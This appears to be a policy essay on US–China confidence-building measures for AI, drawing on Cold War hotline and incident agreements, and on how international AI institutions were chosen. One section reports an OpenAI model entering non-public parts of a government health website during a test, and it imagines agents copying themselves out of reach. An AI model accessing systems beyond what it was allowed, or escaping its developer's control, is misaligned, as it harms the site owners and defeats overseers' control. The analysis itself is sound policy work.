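The United States and China build most frontier AI but have no AI treaty with each other. Between 2023 and 2025 they held one official meeting on AI risks and agreed on a one-sentence statement about nuclear weapons. In 2026 they added a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. These are confidence-building measures, steps rivals take to lower the risk of misreading each other without limiting their weapons or technology. The United States and the Soviet Union developed many such measures during the Cold War, and commentators often cite one of them, the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, as a model for AI.

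### What the superpowers agreed

Confidence-building measures come in four main kinds. Communication measures let leaders reach each other quickly, and notification measures require governments to report certain events. Under transparency measures, rivals regularly exchange information about their forces. Restraint measures ban provocative behaviour, such as practising attacks on the other side's ships.

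The hotline came first. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent urgent messages home through a telegraph company's runner. According to Lawfare, the ambassador later recalled that his staff "could only pray" that they would be delivered. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link for emergencies, which President Kennedy (1963) called "a limited but practical step forward".

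The red telephone was really a teletype machine. Its cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The agreement, reproduced in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), required each government to keep the link working, name the agencies responsible for it, and deliver messages promptly to its leader.

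The hotline agreement did not define an emergency. FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* recounts that American negotiators had argued in December 1962 that listing every possible use in advance was neither necessary nor desirable. The United States used the hotline during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to prevent a misunderstanding about its fleet movements in the Mediterranean. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* reports that President Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against using hackers to disrupt the American election.

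Later measures were more specific. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) lists the events each side must report. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 followed years of harassment and occasional collisions between American and Soviet warships. In 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow whose staff exchange routine messages around the clock.

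| Measure | Main kind | Trigger | Who acts | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Communication | An emergency, as either leader sees it | The two leaders and the agencies that run the link | Prompt delivery to the other leader, but no duty to reply |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Notification | A possible accidental detonation, unidentified objects on missile-warning systems, or interference with those systems, if nuclear war could result; also planned missile launches towards the other country | The two governments | Immediate notice of incidents, and advance notice of launches; the owner of a stray weapon tries to make it harmless |
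| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Restraint | Warships or military aircraft operating near each other on or over the high seas | Commanders; naval attachés pass on reports | Keep clear and avoid mock attacks; exchange information about collisions; review the agreement every year |
| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | Notification and transparency | An event or data exchange that an agreement covers | Duty officers in both capitals | A message over a dedicated link |

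Negotiators built each agreement on earlier ones. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres first carried launch notices that the 1971 agreement already required, and in 1988 the superpowers extended the requirement to all launches of long-range ballistic missiles. In 2013 the United States and Russia began using the same centres to warn each other about cyber incidents that could be mistaken for attacks. This arrangement resembles an AI incident channel more closely than the hotline does, though it gets much less attention.

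The hotline could work without a defined trigger because either leader could decide when to use it, but a duty to notify needs one so that officials know which events to report.

### Geneva, 14 May 2024

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their governments held the talks in Geneva six months later. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the ministries responsible for science and industry.

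American officials said before the talks that they would discuss the risks of advanced AI but would not negotiate over export controls or offer technical cooperation. China wanted to discuss the controls, which stopped its companies from buying the best American chips.

The two governments published separate accounts. The United States called the talks "candid and constructive" and said its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. It also stressed the need for open lines of communication. China called the talks in-depth, professional and constructive, objected to American "restrictions and suppression" in AI, and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology. Both governments mentioned AI's risks and opportunities.

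The delegations issued no joint text and set no public date for another round, and no further round took place while Biden was in office. Without an agreed record, outsiders could not tell whether the officials had settled on even a list of risks. The meeting was still useful as a first contact, because officials now knew who their counterparts were. By Cold War standards, it was a conversation that might have led to a confidence-building measure.

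### The Lima sentence

Biden and Xi got further on 16 November 2024, when they met in Lima during a summit of Pacific countries. Both governments said the leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The leaders also agreed to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it prudently and responsibly.

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* describes the leaders' sentence as an agreement that AI should never have the power to decide to launch a nuclear war. That is a fair summary of what the leaders probably meant, but the sentence is narrower and doesn't mention AI. It commits each side only to keeping people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders did not define control, sign a document or provide for any checks.

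They also left out everything that happens before the decision. If an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles and recommends a response, and a president with a few minutes to decide follows the recommendation, a person has still made the decision, so the country has arguably kept its promise. American policy was already stricter. In 2022 the Biden administration had promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Biden therefore made no new concession in Lima, where Xi accepted part of existing American policy.

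The sentence is a restraint measure, and American officials had already treated the idea behind it as part of nuclear arms control. In a June 2023 speech to the Arms Control Association, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, suggested measures for the five recognised nuclear powers. He listed human control of nuclear weapons alongside older measures such as missile launch notices and crisis communication channels. Shortly before the Geneva talks, Paul Dean of the State Department said Washington would welcome a commitment from China and Russia like the one the United States, Britain and France had already made. That earlier commitment gave American officials a recent model for the wording.

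There is no similar evidence for Geneva. In the American account of the November 2023 summit, the Cold War appears only in a statement that competition should not turn into a new one. Chinese officials often use the phrase "Cold War mentality" to criticize American policy, so they had little reason to present the talks as a revival of Cold War practice.

### The scientists' dialogues

Unofficial talks between experts, which diplomats call "Track II", began well before the Geneva meeting. Brookings says that five years of discussions between its experts and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy laid the groundwork for the Lima agreement. Brookings has an interest in claiming credit, and the fact that the talks came first doesn't prove they influenced the agreement. But its account examines several cases from the American–Soviet rivalry to show what AI might have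 done in them, so the participants clearly did reason from the Cold War.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western computer scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. Supporters often compare these meetings to the Pugwash conferences of the Cold War. In their Beijing statement of March 2024, the participants recalled that scientific and governmental coordination had helped avert nuclear catastrophe. They proposed red lines for AI, including bans on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval and on systems that carry out serious cyberattacks.

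Like the Pugwash conferences, the AI dialogues allowed scientists who know the technology to discuss dangers that their governments were not ready to negotiate over, and to pass ideas to officials when they got home. Pugwash scientists did this before the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But many leading nuclear scientists had worked on government weapons programmes and advised ministers. Companies control most frontier AI, so an academic who wins over an official may still not know what the leading laboratories have built.

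*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, a June 2024 Lawfare article, used the precedent of the 1963 Washington–Moscow hotline to argue for a channel for both civilian and military AI. As an alternative, it suggested that the two countries explicitly agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing hotlines. Such an agreement could also help build a shared habit of using hotlines, which has been harder for Washington and Beijing than setting them up.

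### The calls China did not take

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined. China's defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for dialogue between the two militaries.

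The two countries had agreed on a direct link between their leaders in 1998 and a defence telephone link in 2008, so Austin had a line to use in 2023, but one side did not want to talk. In 1962, by contrast, Soviet and American leaders had wanted to talk but struggled to do so fast enough.

American officials consider a crisis channel most useful when relations are worst. Chinese officials have more often treated military contacts as a result of good relations, and have withdrawn them in protest. In August 2022, China cancelled three sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Some Chinese analysts also worry that reliable channels would encourage American ships and aircraft to take more risks near China's coast, because a phone call could calm any incident. These analysts think the way to prevent a crisis is for American forces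 to stay further away.

Another, simpler explanation may be that a Chinese commander who picks up the phone has no authority to say anything until the party leadership has settled its position. If so, a faster line would not help much.

China accepts some such measures. Military talks resumed after the 2023 summit, and in September 2024 China told the United States in advance that it would fire a long-range missile into the Pacific, although no agreement between them required it to. China seems more willing to give notice of planned events than to take a call during a dispute.

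In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren take the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 as their precedent, rather than a Soviet example. Under the agreement, American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren conclude that such dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The precedent is a sensible choice because China has already accepted it, but Beijing cancelled the maritime talks, among others, in 2022. A dialogue on AI would be at similar risk in the next dispute over Taiwan.

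An AI accident might be easier to discuss than the balloon, because nobody would have ordered it and both governments could blame a company. If an American model were loose in a Chinese network, Chinese officials would probably want to hear about it whatever they thought of Washington. They might be much slower to report an accident at a Chinese company, since doing so could reveal how capable its models were.

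### An incident channel with two names

The Trump administration took up the subject in May 2026. During the president's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). On 20 September, after talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security.

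Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week, and the governments announced a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost the same apart from the names:

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
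| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept using its own. The difference could matter because researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and under that definition an accident with any current model might not qualify as an SI incident. Neither text defines the term, though a short definition could settle the question.

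The leaders also seemed to want different things from the agreement. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said at the White House that AI must always stay under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A confidence-building measure suits a government with that worry because it doesn't limit anyone's technology.

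Journalists compared the channel with the Cold War hotline more readily than officials did. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, attributes the comparison with the red telephone only to "some". According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), Bessent justified the proposal by comparing it to "any cross-border activity" and said that the two leading AI powers should be more open with each other. Neither official text mentions a precedent. The negotiators may have studied the Cold War agreements in private, but on the public evidence, the comparison and the name came from outsiders.

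Bessent said in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November that each country would be able to tell the other quickly about serious incidents involving its own models. The governments also meant to share good practice on testing models before release. Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) quotes him as saying that the channel was still being created. He warned his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries.

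This description makes the channel a notification measure, closer to the 1971 agreement than to the hotline, so the vagueness that American negotiators defended in 1962 is a bigger problem. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements by mid-November did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents the governments should report, or what either side should do after a warning. The governments had not announced a date for the November exchange either. The 1963 memorandum, by contrast, specified four sets of teletype equipment for each side, with a year's supply of spare parts.

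*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a bilateral channel that carries only technical information about incidents. Officials would regularly send non-emergency messages through it to keep it ready, much as the staff of the risk reduction centres do. Its use would be voluntary, so Beijing and Washington could accept it more easily, but it would lack the main strength of the 1971 agreement, which obliges a government to report an accident it would rather hide. Given China's record with crisis calls, a voluntary channel may be the most the two governments could sustain, at least at first.

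### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying the two governments accept that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved.

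The second version is much weaker. If a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets, a human has launched the operation, but the drones are making military decisions alone. VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, so nobody can check which version the leaders accepted. By contrast, both governments had published the short Lima sentence.

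On the same day, Trump, Xi and Putin did issue a joint written declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used those words in 1985, and their governments repeated them in the preamble to the 1988 agreement on missile launches, which Russian Life (2009) reproduces. So officials were willing to copy a Cold War text word for word, but they had no equally familiar sentence to copy for AI, and the competition was still under way. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

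Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or worsen a war.

### If an AI agent escapes a test

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Suppose the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry and the 1971 agreement applied between the United States and China.

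Read literally, Article 2, the main trigger, would not apply, because it covers only accidents, unauthorised acts and other unexplained incidents in which a nuclear weapon might detonate and which could create a risk of nuclear war. Article 3 comes closer, because it covers signs of interference with missile-warning systems or their communications. It would apply to an agent that got into one of those systems if nuclear war could result, whether or not anyone had sent the agent there, but not to an agent that got into a health statistics website.

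The clause can be adapted by replacing the nuclear weapon with an AI agent outside its developer's control, and nuclear war with armed conflict. Its parts then work unevenly:

- **The event.** The model's entry was unauthorised, so this part is easy to apply.
- **The risk.** Looking at health statistics would not start a war, but Chinese officials who found American software in a government network might suspect an attack. Washington would have to guess how Beijing would interpret the intrusion. A possible nuclear detonation leaves far less to guess.
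- **The duty to notify.** In 1971 each government controlled its own warheads. In 2026 the US government would first have to hear about the escape from the company, and OpenAI's leaders had kept quiet for weeks about the German wiki incident. A duty on governments to notify "immediately" would need a matching duty on developers.
- **The duty to make safe.** OpenAI could shut down an agent running on its own computers. If the agent had copied itself elsewhere, the company might not be able to find every copy.

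Article 5 of the 1971 agreement, which allows either government to ask for information about an unexplained nuclear incident, may be more useful than the main trigger. Under a similar rule for AI, Chinese officials who discovered the intruder could ask, before deciding how to respond, whether an American company had lost control of a model. The two governments would not need to agree on a threshold beforehand, and the officials would not have to wait for the company to notice.

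Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe Washington's explanation. A claim that a warhead had gone off by accident would be fairly credible, because no government would detonate one on its rival's territory as a probe. But governments break into each other's networks all the time, and a spy agency caught doing it could also blame a runaway AI model. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could misread a technical event as an attack. Washington could support its explanation with records of the test, but these might also show China what the model could do and how it got out.

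## Why some precedents were taken up and others dropped

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing does not oblige either government to let anyone inspect a laboratory. Most of the other institutions from these years demand just as little, and the usual explanation is that governments wanted it that way. The argument has three steps:

1. Governments avoid arrangements that let outsiders restrict what they or their companies do.
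2. An inspectorate would give outsiders that power, while a report, a summit or a voluntary code gives them hardly any.
3. So governments borrowed from the IPCC and the G7, and left the IAEA alone.

There is plenty of evidence for this. The United States, for example, voted even against a UN panel that may not prescribe policy.

The Council of Europe's convention is harder to explain, because governments concluded it even though it is a binding treaty. One good answer is that the treaty requires little, since governments may choose lighter measures for companies and exempt national security. But that answer changes the argument's first step from the claim that governments were avoiding legal obligations or formal organisation to the claim that they were avoiding outside control.

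The scores in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) fit this revised version. The paper gives fifteen AI governance bodies and texts one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The convention gets four points out of five and the Bletchley summit gets two. Governments evidently accept a good deal of formal structure if nobody can use it to overrule them.

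The shared laboratory is a bigger problem for the argument about sovereignty. Hogarth's "Island" would have required states to give up a lot of sovereignty, because it needed a worldwide monopoly. The European version needed nothing from American or Chinese rivals, and its members would have given up mostly money. The European Commission still chose gigafactories run by industry. Governments can therefore reject an institution that requires little loss of sovereignty because it demands too much of something else.

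Governments' preference for options that preserved their national authority also can't explain which of those options they chose. They didn't add a complaints office to the G7 code, although they already run similar offices under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies and could have added one without giving up any of that authority.

### Fit, hosts, deadlines and ownership

Governments may simply have copied the parts of earlier institutions that suited AI. The International AI Safety Report is the best example. Scientists can review research on AI much as they review research on the climate, so the organisers kept the IPCC's task of reviewing research but dropped its long cycle. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) had recommended much the same.

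Chip controls are the strongest evidence against this explanation. Inspectors could probably detect a very large training run from the hardware it uses, and the United States already exploits the scarcity of advanced chips to protect its lead by restricting sales to China. But no group of governments has used hardware to check one another.

A ready host organisation may matter more than technical fit. The American AI safety institute could open quickly because NIST already had staff, premises and legal standing. Some older institutions also started with a host. Klein and Patrick describe the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created in April 2009, during the financial crisis. The Bank for International Settlements houses and funds the board, whose members rely on a memorandum of understanding rather than a treaty.

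The AI summits do not fit this explanation well, since they have lasted without a permanent host organisation. Belfield points out that whichever government holds the next summit supplies the secretariat. Counting each of those governments as a host would leave the explanation ruling out very little, because almost any willing government would qualify.

The summits also gave people deadlines. Bengio's group published each main edition of its report shortly before a summit. The G7 released its code two days before Bletchley, and the OECD launched the questionnaire three days before Paris. Belfield calls the summits a "hook" for national announcements and gives the American executive order of October 2023 as an example. The timing alone doesn't show that a summit prompted a decision, because a government may hold back a decision it has already made and announce it at the summit.

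A deadline can do little when other governments have to agree, as the Paris summit showed. According to Belfield, Anne Bouverot, who headed the summit, wanted to launch a World AI Organisation there to set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. The French hosts had a plan and a large audience, but the summit produced only a non-binding statement. Governments had also said at Seoul that they hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready before Paris, but the Paris statement contained no such thresholds. Deadlines seem to work best for tasks that one government, company or team of scientists can finish alone.

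The remaining possible explanation for why the IAEA model was dropped is that private companies own the leading AI models. The safety institutes in Britain and the United States can test a model only if its developer agrees. When the IAEA was founded in 1957, by contrast, governments owned the bombs and controlled most nuclear technology, so they could offer inspectors access to it. Klein and Patrick add that a similar body for AI would need to spell out the legal duties of technology companies, which have little commercial reason to slow down.

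The EU's AI Office is the strongest evidence against treating ownership as decisive. It can demand access to a private company's model, and the Commission can order the company to withdraw it. The American government has also shown that it can control private models. *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) describes how an export-control order took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Two weeks later, the government released it to roughly a hundred American institutions.

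International rules for private industry also have precedents. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments rather than airlines, but its members are expected to close their airspace to an airline that breaks the rules. Private ownership explains why the British and American institutes have to ask for access, but not why their governments never passed a law that would let them require it.

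### Settling for good enough

Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, offer a more general account, which they test on the history of trade. They assume that governments have limited time and foresight. Instead of comparing every possible design, officials start with what already exists and look further only if it is clearly inadequate. They have four options, which they consider in this order:

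| Option | Example from trade or world politics | AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Use an existing institution | Governments refer a new virus to the World Health Organization | The EU passes the AI Act; the OECD runs the G7 questionnaire |
| Select among several | A North American trade dispute could go to a regional body or the World Trade Organization | China asks for the UN to be the main channel, while the United States prefers the G7 or direct talks |
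| Change an institution's basic rules | EU governments revise the EU's treaties | Members merge the Global Partnership on AI with the OECD's work |
| Create a new one | Governments found the World Bank and NATO after the Second World War | Britain starts the summits; China proposes a world AI organisation |

Officials choose the first acceptable option they find, even if a better one exists. Jupille and colleagues therefore expect governments to use existing institutions most of the time and to create new ones rarely, most likely after a breakdown or a major crisis.

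The sovereignty argument explains the EU AI Act badly. Jupille and colleagues' account helps because it counts ordinary EU legislation as using an existing institution. Member states had long accepted the Commission's authority over their single market, so giving it power over AI models was a much smaller step than founding a world agency with the same power would have been.

It also explains why governments built so little of what experts recommended. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) weighed six trade-offs in designing an international AI organisation and favoured a highly institutionalised body with binding powers to make rules, settle disputes and enforce decisions. According to *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), one school of political scientists expects states to found organisations when they lack information or can't trust one another's promises, and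 to design them around those problems. States face both problems with AI, but they settled for much less than the 2020 paper favoured.

The main difficulty for Jupille and colleagues' account is that governments created the summits, Bengio's report and the UN panel between 2023 and 2025 without a crisis. The panel could be classed as use of an existing institution, since the General Assembly set it up under its usual powers, and Jupille and colleagues admit that their categories overlap. But if every new body set up by an existing one counts as use, hardly any evidence could contradict their account.

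*Foundations for the Future* (2021) takes up a suggestion by the political scientists Alter and Raustiala that adding an institution can be easier than changing or dismantling an old one. The history of AI governance supports this for weak institutions. Britain could start a summit series by sending invitations, whereas widening the IAEA's mandate would have meant reopening a treaty. Governments were willing to start new meetings and reports but reluctant to create permanent organisations with real powers.

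### Many bodies with no one in charge

Klein and Patrick expected this sort of outcome in March 2024. They argued that AI would end up governed by a "regime complex", overlapping institutions, none of which has authority over the others. Their main example is climate policy, which involves treaties, the IPCC, development banks, special funds and networks of cities.

Klein and Patrick thought this arrangement suited AI because governments had several jobs to do at once, from improving scientific understanding to limiting military dangers. A group could admit only the countries it needed for a particular job, and governments could start without a treaty. Klein and Patrick also recognized that institutions might duplicate one another's work or leave gaps, and that dissatisfied countries could turn to a more favorable forum or found a rival one.

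Klein and Patrick were right about the general picture, and Geith (2026) describes the result in the same terms in *The AI governance regime complex*. They were less accurate about how the work would be divided. They thought governments might turn Bengio's report into a permanent scientific body, but the UN created a separate panel and the report continued alongside it. Guey and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which Geith and others coded more than a hundred AI governance institutions and found that they were only weakly specialised.

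The warning about rival institutions has also held up. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced that China would create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Any sovereign state could join, whereas members of the Global Partnership on AI had to commit to shared democratic values. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, regard the plan as an attempt to contest the rules of Western-led groups. In June 2026 they gave the organization one point out of five for formal structure because it had little more than a name, a host city and a statement of purpose.

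Opinions differ on whether a fragmented system needs repair. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* argues that well-connected texts can keep such a system coherent, and gives the example of a Hiroshima report that also helps a company meet the EU's transparency rules. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) treats fragmentation as a danger and calls for a framework centred on the UN.

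Almost any outcome short of a single world agency would have matched the regime complex, which weakens it as an explanation. Klein and Patrick give good reasons to expect many institutions, but they don't explain why an IPCC for AI got further than a CERN for AI.

### The cases side by side

In the table, a plus sign means the explanation would have led us to expect what happened, and a minus sign means the opposite. A zero means the case provides little evidence either way.

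| Case | Low sovereignty cost | Technical fit | Ready host | Summit deadline | Private ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency (not built) | + Outsiders would enter company sites | 0 Inspectors can count chips but not copied models | + No world body already inspects AI | + No summit set a date for one | + Companies hold the models |
| European shared laboratory (not built) | − Members would give up mostly money | + AI needs secrecy, unlike particle physics | − The EU already had EuroHPC | 0 Paris brought a different project | + Rich companies compete for chips and staff |
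| AI safety institutes | + Each answers to its own government | + Testers can measure a model's skills | + NIST and similar agencies took them in | + The first two came with Bletchley | + They test by consent |
| AI summits | + Their statements bind nobody | 0 Leaders can meet about anything | − They have no permanent staff | 0 The summits are themselves the deadlines | + Hosts invited companies and took their promises |
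| International AI Safety Report | + Governments approve nothing | + Reviews suit AI if they are quick | + A British institute runs the secretariat | + Each main edition preceded a summit | + Writers rely on what companies publish |
| UN scientific panel | + It may not prescribe policy | + It reviews existing research | + The UN supplies the secretariat | − It came from the General Assembly | + It cannot demand company data |
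| G7 code | + It is voluntary | 0 A questionnaire suits any industry | + The OECD runs the reporting | + Both launches came days before summits | + Companies describe themselves |
| Council of Europe convention | 0 It binds, but loosely | 0 Human rights duties suit any technology | + The Council had drafters and model clauses | − Work began before the first summit | + Governments can go easier on companies |
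| US–China incident channel | + It limits neither side's technology | 0 Nobody has defined an incident | − They announced a new channel despite existing hotlines | + It came with a state visit | 0 Companies own the models, but governments run the channel |

Adding up the signs in the table would be misleading. Private ownership has the most pluses partly because almost any weak institution fits it, since we would expect weak institutions if companies held the power. The person filling in the table also knows how each case turned out, which makes it tempting to find a reason that fits.

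Even perfect entries would prove little, because five conditions that can each be present or absent give 32 possible combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine. The cases also aren't independent, since the same few governments were behind most of them and the Bletchley hosts commissioned the report. Hatz passes on similar warnings about lessons from nuclear history, which happened only once, so we can't directly observe what a different choice would have led to.

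France and Canada wanted a panel like the IPCC in 2018, but American resistance in the G7 helped turn the plan into something else. The UN created such a panel in 2025, and other countries appointed its members over American objections.

The precedent was the same both times, but the United States had an effective veto only in the smaller group. Much else had changed by 2025, including the arrival of ChatGPT, so the choice of forum may not fully explain the different outcome. Still, the power to block a proposal is probably a sixth explanation, in addition to the five in the table.

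### Were the analogies only justifications?

Khong distinguishes between using analogies to make decisions and using them to justify decisions already made. If ministers used analogies only for justification, a sceptic could argue that nobody took up or dropped a precedent, and that the move away from the IAEA was only a change in rhetoric.

If the sceptic is right, speakers should apply the same famous precedent to different projects as their needs change, and the older institution's rules should have no visible effect on the new one's texts. Speakers have certainly reused precedents this way. Von der Leyen promised a research council modelled on CERN, then also compared industry-run data centres to CERN. British ministers have cited the Vaccine Taskforce as a precedent for both AI safety work and better public services.

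Drafters sometimes borrowed text that few voters would ever notice. The Council of Europe's drafters copied a clause for federal countries from the cybercrime convention, and the G7's drafters repeated unusual phrases from the White House commitments. The simplest explanation is that they found the text useful, rather than that they hoped to win over the public.

Hatz also found that analogies can affect a debate even when they don't provide a template. Scholars use the nuclear comparison to describe rivalry and draw warnings from failures such as the Baruch Plan. The comparison can also make a drastic proposal respectable enough to discuss. The UN's advisory body did consider an agency like the IAEA, but decided not to recommend one.

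Nuclear comparisons returned in September 2026, as Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported in the week before world leaders met in New York. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the body he was proposing with Finland to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The two countries called for an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring countries together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability. The first two tasks resemble the IAEA's, so the comparison has some substance, but the proposal is still far from becoming an institution.

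Sceptics are therefore right that analogies had no real influence on the gigafactories, but analogies did shape much of the drafting. Even if they had shaped nothing, we would still need to explain why governments built institutes and panels instead of an inspectorate.

### Is it too early to judge?

The other objection is that three years is far too short. The IAEA's inspectors gained their broad powers over decades. Commercial courts were also slow to appear. Jupille and colleagues write that merchants in Egypt were calling for a way to settle trade disputes by the mid-nineteenth century, but the Mixed Courts, the first international tribunals of their kind, opened only in 1876.

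If AI followed the nuclear timetable, with ChatGPT's release in 2022 in place of the bombs of 1945, the dates would be:

- founding of the agency: 1957 − 1945 = 12 years, so 2034
- broad safeguards under a treaty: 1970 − 1945 = 25 years, so 2047

The starting point is arbitrary, but the calculation shows how little the absence of an agency in 2026 proves. On this view, we should expect existing bodies to gain powers gradually. Belfield set out such a path in September 2024, with five stages leading to an international AI agency. By November 2026 governments had got about this far:

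| Belfield's stage | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Institutes test the next generation of models | Done, with the developers' consent |
| The network of institutes shares data and methods | Members agreed guidance on methods, but Washington briefly asked companies to withhold models from Britain |
| Summits develop common safeguards | The summits moved on to broader subjects |
| Outsiders monitor compliance | Researchers compare companies' reports, and six companies have promised to use outside auditors |
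| Inspectors try out data centre audits | No international body does this |

There has been some progress, most of it at an early stage, but the comparison with the IAEA has a weakness. The IAEA's founders gave it a limited right to inspect, which governments later widened. No AI body outside the EU has even a limited right to examine a company's model without the company's consent, so governments have less to build on.

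Delay could also make agreement harder. Accascina warns that arrangements between AI companies and their home governments are becoming harder to change, and that officials will find it easier to extend them than to build something international. Jupille and colleagues point out that governments sometimes bargain less hard when they can't foresee who will gain. That uncertainty may have helped at Bletchley in 2023, when leaders knew little about frontier AI. By 2026 the US and Chinese governments had a much clearer idea of what they might lose.

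Nuclear history can support either view. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who found that the shock of the atomic bomb made radical proposals respectable for only a few years after 1944. But she also cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other, which would mean that waiting helped.

The incidents of summer 2026 are an early test of Jupille and colleagues' expectation that governments look beyond existing institutions in a crisis. Some governments did so by signing the appeal by Norway and Finland, which had 22 signatories on 22 September, including Germany, Spain and the European Commission, and more by the Bridgetown summit two months later. The signatories want UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore a new institution, which is close to the order Jupille and colleagues describe.

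The largest AI powers responded with lighter measures. Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026), citing Politico, reported that the United States, China, Britain, France and Italy had not signed the appeal in September. The United States chose a voluntary accord with six companies and an incident channel with China. Either the shock was too small or the most influential governments still found their existing arrangements good enough.

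"Too early" can serve as an excuse indefinitely unless someone sets a date. Guterres asked in November for a framework within a year. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's (2025) plan for the United States and China to begin talks at once so that an initial UN-convened agency could exist by 2028. If by that year any international body outside the EU has gained even a narrow right to examine frontier models, the case for patience will look much stronger. Another set of declarations would weaken it, though someone using the timeline that began in 1945 as a guide could still ask for six more years.
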